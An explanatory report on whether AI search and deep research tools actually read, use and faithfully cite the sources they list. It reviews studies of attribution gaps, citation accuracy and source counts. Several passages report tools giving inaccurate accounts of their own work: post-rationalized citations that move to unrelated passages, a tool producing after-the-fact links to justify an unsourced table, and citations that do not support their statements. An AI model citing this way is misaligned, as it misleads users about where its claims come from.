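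In a tool with several agents, one model may read a page while another writes the report. The page arguably counts as read if the first model's notes are reliable, just as a company can say it has reviewed a contract when one of its lawyers has. Hirsch and colleagues checked sentences from AI-Q, an open-source research tool from Nvidia, against the material each agent had received. They found mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences in its researcher agents' notes, counting both unsupported statements and faulty citations. Only 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had a problem, but the snippets faced an easier test that checked only for missing context.

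When the researchers replaced the notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited, the share of claims in the final report that the cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. It is fair to say that the tool read a page if a subagent read it, but a user might wrongly assume that the model writing the report also received the page's text. If that model received only the title, the page can support a statement in the report only if the subagent's findings reached the model in some other form.

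QUEST, an open research agent in Singha Roy and colleagues' study, visited 74% of the pages it cited, by far the highest share of any system tested. But a separate model read each page and gave the agent only selected evidence and a short summary. Anyone relying only on the log of visits would overestimate how much of the pages the agent itself had seen.

The last case is a page that a model opens and rejects after one paragraph. Rejecting sources is part of the research a tool does, so a user has reason to count such pages when measuring how widely the tool searched, but not when measuring how much material the report is based on, because nothing from them went into it.

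It is also hard to tell from a log whether a model stopped reading after one paragraph. A tool typically passes a block of text to the model all at once, so the log records what the model received but not which part led it to reject the source. Searches within a page leave a clearer record. The OpenAI agent in Sharma and Suchdev's study made 22 such searches, most often for capital expenditures. Looking up one figure in a long company filing is normal and may be all the report needs, but it isn't the same as reading the filing.

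The forum user who found unrelated websites in the Sources panel suggested that ChatGPT log whether it had only listed a file, seen its metadata, accessed part of its text, or accessed all of it. These levels would distinguish titles, snippets and full pages. They would not show which agent received the text, so a page that only a subagent read could still appear as "full text access".

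## Pages in the log that the report does not cite

A report usually cites only some of the addresses in its search log, which is the record of searches and addresses that the provider discloses for the run. The attribution gap is the number of addresses in the log minus the number that the report cites. If the log of the invented run about electric buses held all 85 distinct addresses, the 12 cited sources would leave a gap of 73 pages, although only three of them shaped the report.

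### Citing a source and using it

A model can use a page without citing it, as with those three pages, or cite a page it did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the second case with an answer that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving text and then answering from it.) The citation is "faithful" if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already knew the answer and then found a document that supported it, the citation is correct but "post-rationalized", and a reader who follows the link can't tell which of the two happened.

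Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can move to a passage unrelated to the answer. They gave a model five passages and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from one sentence of its answer into a passage that sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case the model had written that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had cited the article on Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

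Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they were built from. All four models were small, and the test measures how often planted words attract a citation, not the share of unfaithful citations in an ordinary report. The test still shows that a count of cited sources can include pages that contributed nothing.

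Outsiders have to estimate from the text how much an answer used a source. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) sorts citations into nominal, general and deep, because listing a source does not show that the answer made substantive use of it. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored the influence of each cited page from 0 to 1. Perplexity cited an average of 16.4 sources per question with a mean influence of 0.06, while ChatGPT cited 6.9 with a mean influence of 0.27.

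More than half of this score depends on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer refers to the page. An answer with few sources tends to refer to each one more often, so ChatGPT's higher score may partly reflect its shorter list. The rest of the score measures shared wording, which the model could have taken from a different page with similar text.

### The attribution gap in 13,929 answers

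Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the attribution gap for 11 commercial search models in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, published in the journal *Data & Policy*. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a site where users put a question to two models and compare the answers. Four of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar and two of Google's Gemini.

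For each answer, the researchers counted the distinct addresses in the search log and subtracted the distinct addresses that the answer cited. Before comparing addresses, they removed parameters, the part after the question mark that often holds a tracking code. This could count different pages as one on a site such as YouTube, where a parameter identifies the video. They left out citations that pointed to nothing and citations to addresses missing from the log, so the difference could not be negative.

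| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median addresses in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median addresses cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with an empty log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers without citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Across all the models, 39% of answers had no gap, but about two fifths of those (15.6% of all answers) had no addresses in the log and so could not have one.

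To predict the gap for a typical question, Strauss and colleagues used a two-stage "hurdle" model, which suits counts with many zeros. The first stage estimates the probability that an answer has any gap, based on the model family, the topic and the length of the answer. The second stage looks only at answers with a gap and estimates its size, based on the same information and the number of addresses in the log. Multiplying the two results gives the expected gap:

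expected gap = P(gap > 0) × E(gap | gap > 0)

The last term is the average gap among answers that have a gap. The researchers applied the model to a current affairs question with five addresses in the log and an answer of 2,089 characters. For Sonar, the probability of a gap was 99.3% and the expected gap was 3.12 addresses. For Gemini, the figures were 70.3% and 3.04, and for GPT-4o they were 10.5% and 0.18.

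Sonar and Gemini have nearly the same expected gap, although Sonar almost always leaves some addresses uncited and Gemini does so less often. Dividing each expected gap by the probability of a gap gives the average number of uncited addresses when there is one, which is about 3.1 for Sonar and about 4.3 for Gemini.

Sonar's predicted gap is smaller than its observed median of five because the standard question has only half as many addresses in the log as Sonar's typical answer. Among answers with a gap, each extra address in the log raised the expected number of uncited addresses by about 13%. Five more addresses would therefore raise it by more than 80%, to between five and six for Sonar. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since every address added to the log widens the gap by one unless the answer cites it. Doubling the length of an answer reduced the expected number of uncited addresses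 by about 11%.

The choice of model is open to question. The preprint *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that a "zero-inflated" model fitted the data better, but the researchers kept the hurdle model because they found it easier to interpret. A zero-inflated model allows zeros to arise in two ways. That seems appropriate here, since an answer has no gap if it cites every address or if its log is empty.

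The preprint also reports that gaps were 76% larger for shopping questions than for other topics. The predictions by topic show a difference of about that size only for GPT-4o. Sonar's predicted gap for shopping was 3.66, within its range of 3.12 to 3.88 for the other topics.

Two models answered every question on LMArena, so the researchers could also compare the answers in pairs. For each pair, they compared the difference in the number of citations with the difference in the number of addresses in the logs, controlling for topic, length and opponent. Each extra address was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. The lowest and highest estimates were both for versions of Sonar, and estimates varied far more between versions from the same company than between companies.

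These estimates probably do not isolate the behaviour of a single model. According to its logs, GPT-4o cited almost every address, so each extra address should add nearly one citation, but the estimates for its four versions were only 0.25 to 0.43. This is probably because the calculation uses the difference between two logs, so the opponent's uncited addresses also lower the estimate.

### What the gap assumes about the log

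Strauss and colleagues treat every address in a log as a page that the model found relevant and consumed. They assume that the provider has already removed the irrelevant ones, and they use "consume", "read" and "search" interchangeably. But the model may not have read these pages. In their statistical model, they call the number of addresses the count of unique search results. If a log lists the results that a search returned, Sonar's gap of five could consist of five pages that the model never opened.

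The invented run shows how much depends on this assumption.

| What the log lists | Addresses in the log | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct surfaced results | 85 | 73 |
| Fetched pages | 30 | 18 |
| Parsed pages | 25 | 13 |
| Used sources | 15 | 3 |
| Cited sources only | 12 | 0 |

The report is the same in every row and does not cite three of the sources used. The gap is three only if the log lists exactly the sources used.

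In the journal version, the researchers acknowledge that logs may include results the model barely used and may omit pages it read. Their uncertainty ranges do not account for this problem. Sonar's range of 2.99 to 3.25 reflects the limited number of answers, and it would be just as narrow if every log listed the wrong pages.

The paper calls the gap between logged and cited pages "ecosystem exploitation", because publishers lose credit and possibly income when a model uses their pages without linking to them. This criticism is fair when a page shaped the answer, but much weaker when the model passed over a search result, since a person using an ordinary search engine would not credit such a result either.

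The study also covered ordinary search models, not deep research tools. An answer of 2,089 characters is about 350 words long. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote an average of 5,298 words per report, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research wrote 8,987. A long report has room for many more citations and draws on a much longer log, so a gap of three addresses per answer is weak evidence of how many a deep research tool would leave uncited.

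### Trimmed search logs

Strauss and colleagues think that OpenAI trimmed GPT-4o's logs to little beyond the addresses that the answers cited, which would make the model's expected gap of 0.18 look like nearly perfect citation. Their evidence is indirect. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations went to addresses missing from its logs, which suggests the logs were incomplete, although the model may have recalled some of these addresses from training. In limited testing, the researchers also saw far more website visits in OpenAI's own interface than in the logs.

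OpenAI may not have deliberately hidden anything. The OpenAI API used in one of Agent Ecosystem Testing's experiments had no "sources" field. If LMArena used the same API for GPT-4o, its logs would contain mostly cited addresses because the API returned no others.

More recent data make it unlikely that GPT-4o cited nearly everything it found. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 80 questions 20 times each to two newer OpenAI models through an API that does list sources. GPT-5.3 returned an average of 27.9 sources and 5.8 citations per answer, and GPT-5.5 returned 25.7 and 5.4. On average, more than 20 listed sources per answer had no citation, though some may be repeats. OpenAI's models and search tools changed between the two studies, so the comparison cannot prove that the 2025 logs were incomplete.

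A source count based on a trimmed log understates how much research the tool did. If the log of the invented run listed only the 12 cited sources, the user could not tell that the model had also received text from 13 other pages. Comparing companies by their attribution gaps would also favour whichever disclosed the least, which is one reason Strauss and colleagues propose a standard log format.

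### Newer figures from ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues also studied the ChatGPT website by recording the data that its server sends to the browser while ChatGPT answers a question. These data include retrieved pages as well as citations. They collected 4,238 runs between March and July 2026, using questions in English and Chinese. The table gives averages per run.

| ChatGPT setting | Searches | Pages retrieved | Pages cited | Retrieved per cited page |
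|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

The actual gaps may be wider than these numbers, because the researchers counted a page as cited if ChatGPT had attached it to a cited reference as supporting material, even if the user never saw it listed separately. The column for retrieved pages excludes this supporting material.

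The Thinking setting is the closest of the four to a deep research tool, since it usually searches in several rounds. It made about 11 times as many searches as 5.3 Instant and retrieved almost four times as many pages (74 versus 19), but it cited only about 40% more (about eight versus about six). The comparison is rough because the Thinking setting answered a smaller set of questions. Still, a user who saw the numbers of retrieved pages might expect a much bigger difference in citations.

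In the same study, the researchers ran each question 20 times with the two settings that had the most data, 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant. Over 40% of the addresses retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Addresses that appeared more often were more likely to be cited, though the link was modest. Much of an uncited list may therefore be results that happened to appear once.

Uncited pages also tended to have shorter snippets. About 17% of the cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of the uncited ones. ChatGPT may have opened some of the uncited pages and read more. But if it worked mainly from snippets, it had little text to use from most uncited pages, which is another reason not to count every address in a log as a page it read.

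### Gaps in research tools

There is less evidence on research tools, but some of the gaps are larger. In the United Nations University test, Perplexity scanned 120 websites and cited eight sources, a ratio of 15 to one. Its report was supposed to compare AI models, but one of the eight sources was a paper about a music centre in Banda Aceh, Indonesia. The paper was behind a paywall, so it is unclear how much of it the tool could have read.

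The author then repeated the prompt, also allowing web and social media sources. The tool reviewed 130 sources and cited four links, all to Reddit. The report included a table attributed to unspecified "user reports", and the author asked where they came from. The tool replied with four Reddit links, three of which were not in the report. It may have used those three pages without citing them, or found them afterwards to justify the table. The author couldn't tell which, because the reply did not explain how the tool had made the table.

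Two runs by one person show that a ratio of 15 or even 30 to one can occur, but not how often.

In a more systematic study, *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Ai2's Asta ten questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact, and repeated them four days later. Asta can retrieve up to 256 passages for a question. It retrieved an average of 249, ranging only from 235 to 255, while the number of papers it cited ranged from eight to 42.

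An interface that displayed the passages would therefore show about 250 for almost any question, mainly because of a limit the designers chose. Asta then selects the 50 most relevant passages and drops the other 200 or so before it starts writing, however good they are. Several passages can also come from one paper, so 250 passages may represent fewer than 250 sources.

The researchers found no relationship between the number of papers that Asta's search marked as relevant and the number that the report cited. Their published figures give a weak correlation of about 0.3 in each round, but ten questions are too few to distinguish this from no relationship or a moderate one. The figures do rule out a simple policy such as citing every relevant paper. For the question with the most relevant papers, the search marked 45 and 47 in the two rounds, and the reports cited 22 and 26.

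The attribution gap can be negative when calculated by subtraction, because Asta sometimes cites more papers than its search marked as relevant. One reason may be that Asta can cite a study that it knows only from a mention in a retrieved passage, using the study's abstract. The attribution gap works as a measure only if all the cited sources come from the log.

The papers Asta left out also changed between rounds, even though the questions stayed the same. For a question on open access publishing, the second report cited 13 of the first report's 38 papers, although the search retrieved nearly the same number of passages both times. For another question, the second report cited 21 of the first report's 22 papers.

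Other agents vary even more. When Sharma and Suchdev repeatedly asked for a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet, any two reports by the Anthropic agent shared an average of only 5% of their sources. Its 18 reports cited 391 different sources, while the OpenAI agent's 18 reports cited 21. Many of the Anthropic agent's sources were probably interchangeable. If ten pages report the same quarterly revenue, the agent needs to cite only one, and the other nine can remain in the log uncited without the agent having missed or hidden anything.

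### Why good research leaves many pages uncited

A large gap can be a sign of careful work. Someone who writes a literature review also leaves out many of the papers they look at, because the papers are irrelevant, repeat a better source or have serious flaws. Some uncited pages serve as checks. Suppose the tool in the bus example finds the price of an electric bus in a manufacturer's brochure and then opens three news articles to confirm it. The report may cite only the brochure, but the articles made the figure more reliable.

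Several comparisons suggest that wide searching helps. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, found that better reports tended to come from systems that searched and inspected sources more often, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. More capable models may both search more and write better reports, so the correlation does not show that extra searches caused the higher scores.

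Huang and colleagues ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in different systems. In their own system, it made about ten searches per question and scored 45.4% for coverage of the subject. In LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source tool, it made 134 searches and scored 57.1%. The second system also searched the live web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia and wrote reports about five times as long, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra searches.

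Discarding material may be part of the benefit of deep research. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) compared deep research with a simpler method of retrieving text and answering from it. It found that deep research had a clearer advantage in keeping distracting evidence out of the report than in finding more relevant evidence. A tool that does this well will have more uncited pages than one that cites whatever it finds.

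But tools also leave out material that belonged in the report. Huang and colleagues compared the retrieved material with the reports and found that details were lost most often. Depending on the model, the reports included 66% to 90% of the facts one step from the main subject that the retrieved material fully covered, but only 16% to 46% of such facts three steps away.

The best model in that test, Qwen3.8 Max, kept 65.6% of the covered facts, and the worst, Qwen3.7 Plus, kept 36.4%. On the full set of questions, both made about ten searches per run, and Qwen3.8 Max retrieved an average of 74 pages while Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved 63. Someone who saw only the search and page counts would have little reason to suspect that Qwen3.7 Plus discarded relevant facts far more often.

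## Whether more listed sources mean a better-supported report

A long source list helps a reader only if the listed pages support the report's statements. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues measured how often the pages do. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, but it describes the products as they were on August 27, 2025.

The researchers put 303 questions to four AI search engines and five research tools. They took 168 of the questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates, and worded them to favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The companies' APIs did not return all the data needed, so the researchers used browser scripts to collect each answer, its citations and its source list from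 the public websites. The audit therefore covers listed sources, which users see, and not the addresses in a search log.

### Two matrices and a worked example

A language model split each answer into statements and marked which ones were relevant to the question, as opposed to filler such as introductions. The researchers then built two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. A mark in the citation matrix means the statement cites the source. A mark in the factual support matrix means the source's text supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model judged factual support for every pair of statement and source.

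The table below combines both matrices for a very short invented report on electric buses, with four relevant statements and four listed sources.

| Statement | A: brochure | B: news article | C: transport study | D: blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Electric buses cost more to buy | Supports, cited | Supports | | |
| 2. Electric buses cost less to run | Supports | Supports, cited | | |
| 3. The depot would need new wiring | | | Supports, cited | |
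| 4. The town would break even in six years | | | Cited | |

The share of uncited sources is the fraction of listed sources that no statement cites. Only source D is uncited, so the share is one in four, or 25%. The share of unsupported statements is the fraction of relevant statements that no listed source supports. Statement 4 cites C, but neither C nor any other listed source supports it, so this share is also 25%.

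DeepTRACE also measures individual citations. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, which is three out of four in the example. Citation thoroughness considers every pairing of a statement with a listed source that supports it, and measures the share that the report cites. The example has five such pairs and the report cites three, or 60%.

Source necessity is harder to define. In the strict sense, a listed source is necessary if some statement in the report would lose its support without it. Only C qualifies, because A and B can replace each other, so 25% of the listed sources are necessary. DeepTRACE instead defines source necessity as the smallest share of the listed sources that can support all the relevant statements. Excluding statement 4, which no source supports, C and either A or B are enough, so the share is 50%.

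Finding the smallest such group is a set cover problem, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe computing a minimum vertex cover, which is a different problem. If a line is drawn between each statement and each source that supports it, a set cover has to give every statement at least one source, while a vertex cover has to touch every line. A and B each support the same two statements, which makes four lines, and A touches only two of them. Adding B covers the other two, so the smallest vertex cover has three members (A, B and C) and necessity rises to 75%. B therefore counts as necessary even though A already supports everything that B does.

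In the paper's worked example, the researchers name sources 1, 2 and 3 as a possible minimum vertex cover. But source 4 also supports the first statement, so a vertex cover would have to include either source 4 or that statement. Their answer can only be right as a set cover.

### What the audit found

The table gives DeepTRACE's averages per report for six research tools. Some numbers are approximate because they are the average list length multiplied by the average percentage.

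| Tool | Listed sources | Uncited | Cited, approx. | Necessary | Necessary, approx. | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0% | 18 | 87.5% | 16 | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 19 | 63.2% | 36 | 74.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 198.6 | 0% | 199 | 42.7% | 85 | 62.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 28 | 33.1% | 11 | 53.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 3 | 5.5% | Under 1 | 97.5% |
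| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 2 | 31.2% | 1 | 90.2% |

YouChat is You.com's chatbot, and ARI is another of the company's research tools. The preprint by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), also titled *DeepTRACE*, does not include ARI. The figures for the other five tools are the same in both versions.

GPT-5's results suggest that a tool can use nearly everything it lists. It cited all of its 18 or so sources, and about 16 of them were necessary by DeepTRACE's measure. YouChat listed 57 sources but cited only about 19, almost the same number as GPT-5. YouChat's reports were also less well supported. About three quarters of their relevant statements had no support from any listed source, compared with one in eight for GPT-5.

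YouChat's 36 necessary sources outnumber its 19 cited ones. This is possible because a source can support a statement that doesn't cite it.

Answers with short source lists weren't reliably better supported either. Copilot and Perplexity had the shortest lists and the highest shares of unsupported statements. Comparisons between tools from the same company gave mixed results. You.com's ordinary search engine listed 3.5 sources and left 30.8% of its relevant statements unsupported, a far smaller share than its deep research tool, which listed 57. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 search listed 3.4 sources and left 47.0% unsupported, a far larger share than GPT-5 deep research, which listed 18. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of sources, since the research tools also wrote much longer answers.

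### Problems with DeepTRACE's figures

The printed formula for uncited sources divides cited sources by listed sources, which gives the cited share instead. This looks like a mistake, because the researchers rate a low figure as good. GPT-5's 0% also can't mean that it cited nothing, since its reports averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations per report.

Gemini's 14.5% may be the share of listed sources that its reports cited, rather than the share they left uncited. The reports averaged 24 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about five citations per report. Five citations could cover 14.5% of Gemini's 33 sources, but not the 28 sources that the other reading requires. If 14.5% is the cited share, Gemini left about 28 sources uncited. YouChat's figure fits both readings, because its reports had about 42 citations, enough for 19 cited sources or, if the printed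 formula applies, for 38. ARI's 0% fits neither, because its roughly 66 citations could not have covered all 199 sources and must have covered some.

A few reports with very long source lists could skew the averages, so these checks do not prove an error, but they do allow a more cautious reading of the table. A report cannot cite more sources than it has citations, so an average YouChat report left at least about 15 of its 57 sources uncited, and an average ARI report left more than 130 of its 199 uncited.

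The necessity figures have a similar problem. One source per statement is always enough, so the smallest supporting group can't be larger than the number of statements. Yet ARI's figure implies about 85 necessary sources for reports that average 39 statements. The researchers may have counted every source that supports at least one statement, which in the bus example would again give three sources instead of two. If so, GPT-5's 87.5% is the share of its sources that supported any statement, and the share that was necessary was probably lower.

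Oddly, GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on relevance, necessity and citation thoroughness, and its share of unsupported statements was 12.5%, the difference between 87.5% and 100%. This may be a coincidence, but averages over 303 questions seldom match so closely. GPT-5 is also the only tool in the table that did well on all three source measures.

Most of the measures also depend on the model that judged whether a source supports a statement. When two people checked 100 of these judgements by hand, the correlation between their labels and the model's was 0.62. If half of the statement-source pairs were truly supported, this would correspond to agreement on about 81% of them, with the model wrong on roughly one in five. In the preprint, the researchers call the model judge a limiting factor, but they ran about 80,000 checks, too many to do by hand.

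The judge's mistakes may have made the tools look worse than they were. A statement in a YouChat report counted as supported if the judge accepted any one of some 50 readable sources. If the judge had wrongly accepted 1% of statement-source pairs at random, around 40% of the statements without any real support would have passed. Only about 25% of all relevant statements passed, so wrong acceptances must have been rare. The judge probably overlooked real support more often than it accepted a source that gave none.

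### Citation counts and report quality in 2025

An earlier benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that reports with more citations were better. It tested research tools on 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. It counted "effective citations", meaning distinct pairs of a statement and a cited page that supports it. One page can support several statements, so this is not a count of sources. A separate score compared each report with a reference report for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it followed instructions.

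| Tool | Effective citations per report | Citation accuracy | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 111.2 | 81.4% | 48.9 |
| OpenAI | 40.8 | 78.0% | 47.0 |
| Perplexity | 31.3 | 90.2% | 42.3 |
| Grok | 8.2 | 83.6% | 40.2 |

The tools rank in the same order for effective citations and for quality. But Gemini had an advantage, because an earlier version of its research tool wrote the reference reports and a Gemini model gave the scores. The two rankings also differ among the ordinary search models in the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search had 32.9 effective citations and scored 35.1, while Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had only 8.4 and scored 40.2.

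Perplexity's research tool had the highest citation accuracy of the four. At the published rates, a Gemini report had about 25 citations that did not support their statements, and a Perplexity report had three or four. Gemini would still have suited a reader who wanted as much supported material as possible, but Perplexity was the better choice for someone who planned to rely on any given citation. In DeepTRACE a few months later, Perplexity's citation accuracy was 58.0%, below GPT-5's 79.1%. Changes to the product may explain some of this drop, but the two studies used different questions and judges, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare.

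Padding can also raise the number of effective citations. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes another research system, points out that many tools discard duplicates and pages of low credibility, such as posts on the Chinese platform Baijiahao that copy material from better websites. A tool that kept and cited the copies would gain effective citations without telling the reader anything new.

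### Accuracy at different search depths

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested whether citations become more accurate when a model searches more. The researchers gave 14 language models a search tool and used 130 research questions. Software matched each citation to the sentence or sentences it belonged to and fetched the cited page. The researchers checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was about the same subject and whether it supported the specific facts.

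For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject. The share of citations that passed the factual check was much lower, from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 Mini also produced the most citations. A user who clicks on a citation and skims the page would miss many errors, because the page usually exists and looks relevant.

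In a second experiment, the researchers changed the limit on tool calls for two of the models. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think information overload is the cause. As more text accumulates, a model can still find a page on the right subject but more often attributes a fact to the wrong page.

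The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 accurate citations out of 14, and with a sample that small the true rate could be from about 50% to 95%. Its 45.9% at ten calls could be 45 out of 98. If these were the real counts, the model produced about four times as many accurate citations with ten calls as with two, even though a smaller share of its citations was accurate.

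The method may also penalise longer research. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the model had not meant it to cover. Checking citations one at a time causes another problem, which *A Tale of Two Graphs* raises about DeepResearch Bench. A statement that combines facts from several pages can fail every check because no single page supports all of it. A model that has searched more may write more such statements. These effects could explain part of the decline, but they seem unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's.

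The experiment measures only whether a cited page supports the statement. It does not measure whether the report answered the question or left out something important, which is where more searching should help.

### Evidence that more searching helps

Searching helps with questions that a model can't answer from memory. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Search raised the average share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%.

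The gain comes mostly from the first few searches. When the researchers limited OpenAI's o4-mini to between 0 and 19 searches, accuracy improved a lot with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On unanswerable questions, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", the model did worse the more it could search. Across the nine models, the share of such questions that they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7% with search. A model that has collected a lot of loosely related material may be more inclined to build an answer from it.

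Research reports need more than a single fact, so they probably benefit from more than seven searches. In *LifeSearch*, a benchmark of everyday tasks, systems that took more steps tended to score higher, but there were exceptions. Hy3 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 38.9%, while Kimi K3 averaged 19 and scored 45.8%. Longer reports also tended to score higher, but that link was weaker than the one with steps (a rank correlation of 0.60).

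Wider searching can help by turning up a better source for the same fact. *W&D* (2026), a study of agents that run several searches at once, gives the example of a question on the share of parliamentary seats held by women in Northern Africa in 2021, according to United Nations data. The agent that ran several searches at once found figures in more than one place and chose an official UN report, which had the right answer. The agent that searched one step at a time relied on an unofficial database and got it wrong.

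### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as better. LifeSearch and DRBench Pro, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, score reports on whether they include the required facts, so a tool can score higher by finding more material. Onweller and colleagues measured the share of citations that were accurate, which can fall while the number of correct facts rises. A long report with 60 accurate citations out of 100 may be more useful than a short one with eight out of ten, but its 40 bad citations are harder for a reader to spot than the short report's two.

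Results also depend on whether a study changes how much a model may search or only observes how much it did. *DeepDive* (2025), which describes a search agent trained to find obscure facts, reports both kinds of result. Raising the maximum number of tool calls steadily improved accuracy. But when the agent attempted the same question several times, the attempts that used fewer calls tended to be more accurate, and choosing the answer from the attempt with the fewest calls worked better than choosing the most common answer. This is probably because the agent stops early when it has found something convincing and keeps going when it hasn't.

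The two findings are compatible. A higher limit lets the agent continue when a question is hard, but a long run is often a sign that it had trouble. A user who sees an unusually high source count can't tell whether the tool searched thoroughly or had trouble finding an answer.

Finally, the type of count matters. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on a fixed copy of Wikipedia with the same tools and limits, so the models' logs can be compared fairly directly. The correlations below compare the models' ranking by how much of the subject their reports covered with their ranking by each kind of activity, where 1 would mean an identical order.

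| Activity per run | Range across the seven models | Rank correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 9.9 to 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Pages retrieved | 55 to 119 | 0.6 |
| Calls to open a page | 9.3 to 30.0 | 0.9 |

Models that opened more pages generally covered more, though seven models are too few for exact estimates. The number of pages retrieved by search was a weaker guide, and the number of searches varied too little to predict much. A count of opened pages may therefore be a better measure of the research than a count of search results. Report length may explain part of this link, since the models that opened the most pages mostly also wrote the longest reports. When the researchers asked all seven for reports of 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max, which had written the longest, dropped from 49.1% to 43.3%.

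A larger pool of search results isn't necessarily better than a smaller one. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for finding academic papers, a Qwen model collected 629 candidate papers with 39 tool calls, while a DeepSeek model collected 463 with 61. Both pools contained about 36% of the relevant papers. Qwen's 50 highest-ranked papers included 21.6% of the relevant ones, compared with 23.9% for DeepSeek's.

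Some models retrieve many sources even for small tasks. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested whether models could write a correct bibliography entry for a single paper, including its authors, title and year. GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 sources per entry, and 372 in one case. The study attributes the large differences in retrieval between models to how each company built its search tool. For recent papers, all three models searched for more than 97% of the entries, but only 65% of the details they gave were correct.

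A model can search and read more than another but write a worse report on the same question. Huang and colleagues describe a task about Horn & Hardart, an American restaurant chain that sold food from vending machines. GLM 5.2 made 12 searches, retrieved 112 pages, made 34 calls to open a page and covered 29.2% of the subject in 2,214 words. DeepSeek V4 Flash made nine searches, retrieved 43 pages, made 28 calls to open a page and covered 45.5% in 1,372 words. GLM spent part of its effort revisiting pages and expanding on the background.

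## What users take the number to mean

A high source count is only a weak sign of a good report, so it matters how much users infer from it. The most direct evidence comes from the people who built Gemini Deep Research, who saw how users reacted to the number itself. Most formal studies test related features, such as the citations in an answer or a display of the work a program is doing.

### What the Gemini team saw

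While users wait, they can open the pages in Gemini's live list of websites. Selvan and Sridhar say the users who pushed the number of websites into the thousands were trying to "game that number", which the team had not intended.

Someone who does this is treating the number as a score, but they may only be curious about how far the tool will go. They don't necessarily expect a report based on 2,000 websites to be better than one based on 50. The speakers also didn't say how many users did this, so the story is evidence that people notice the number, but not that they trust it.

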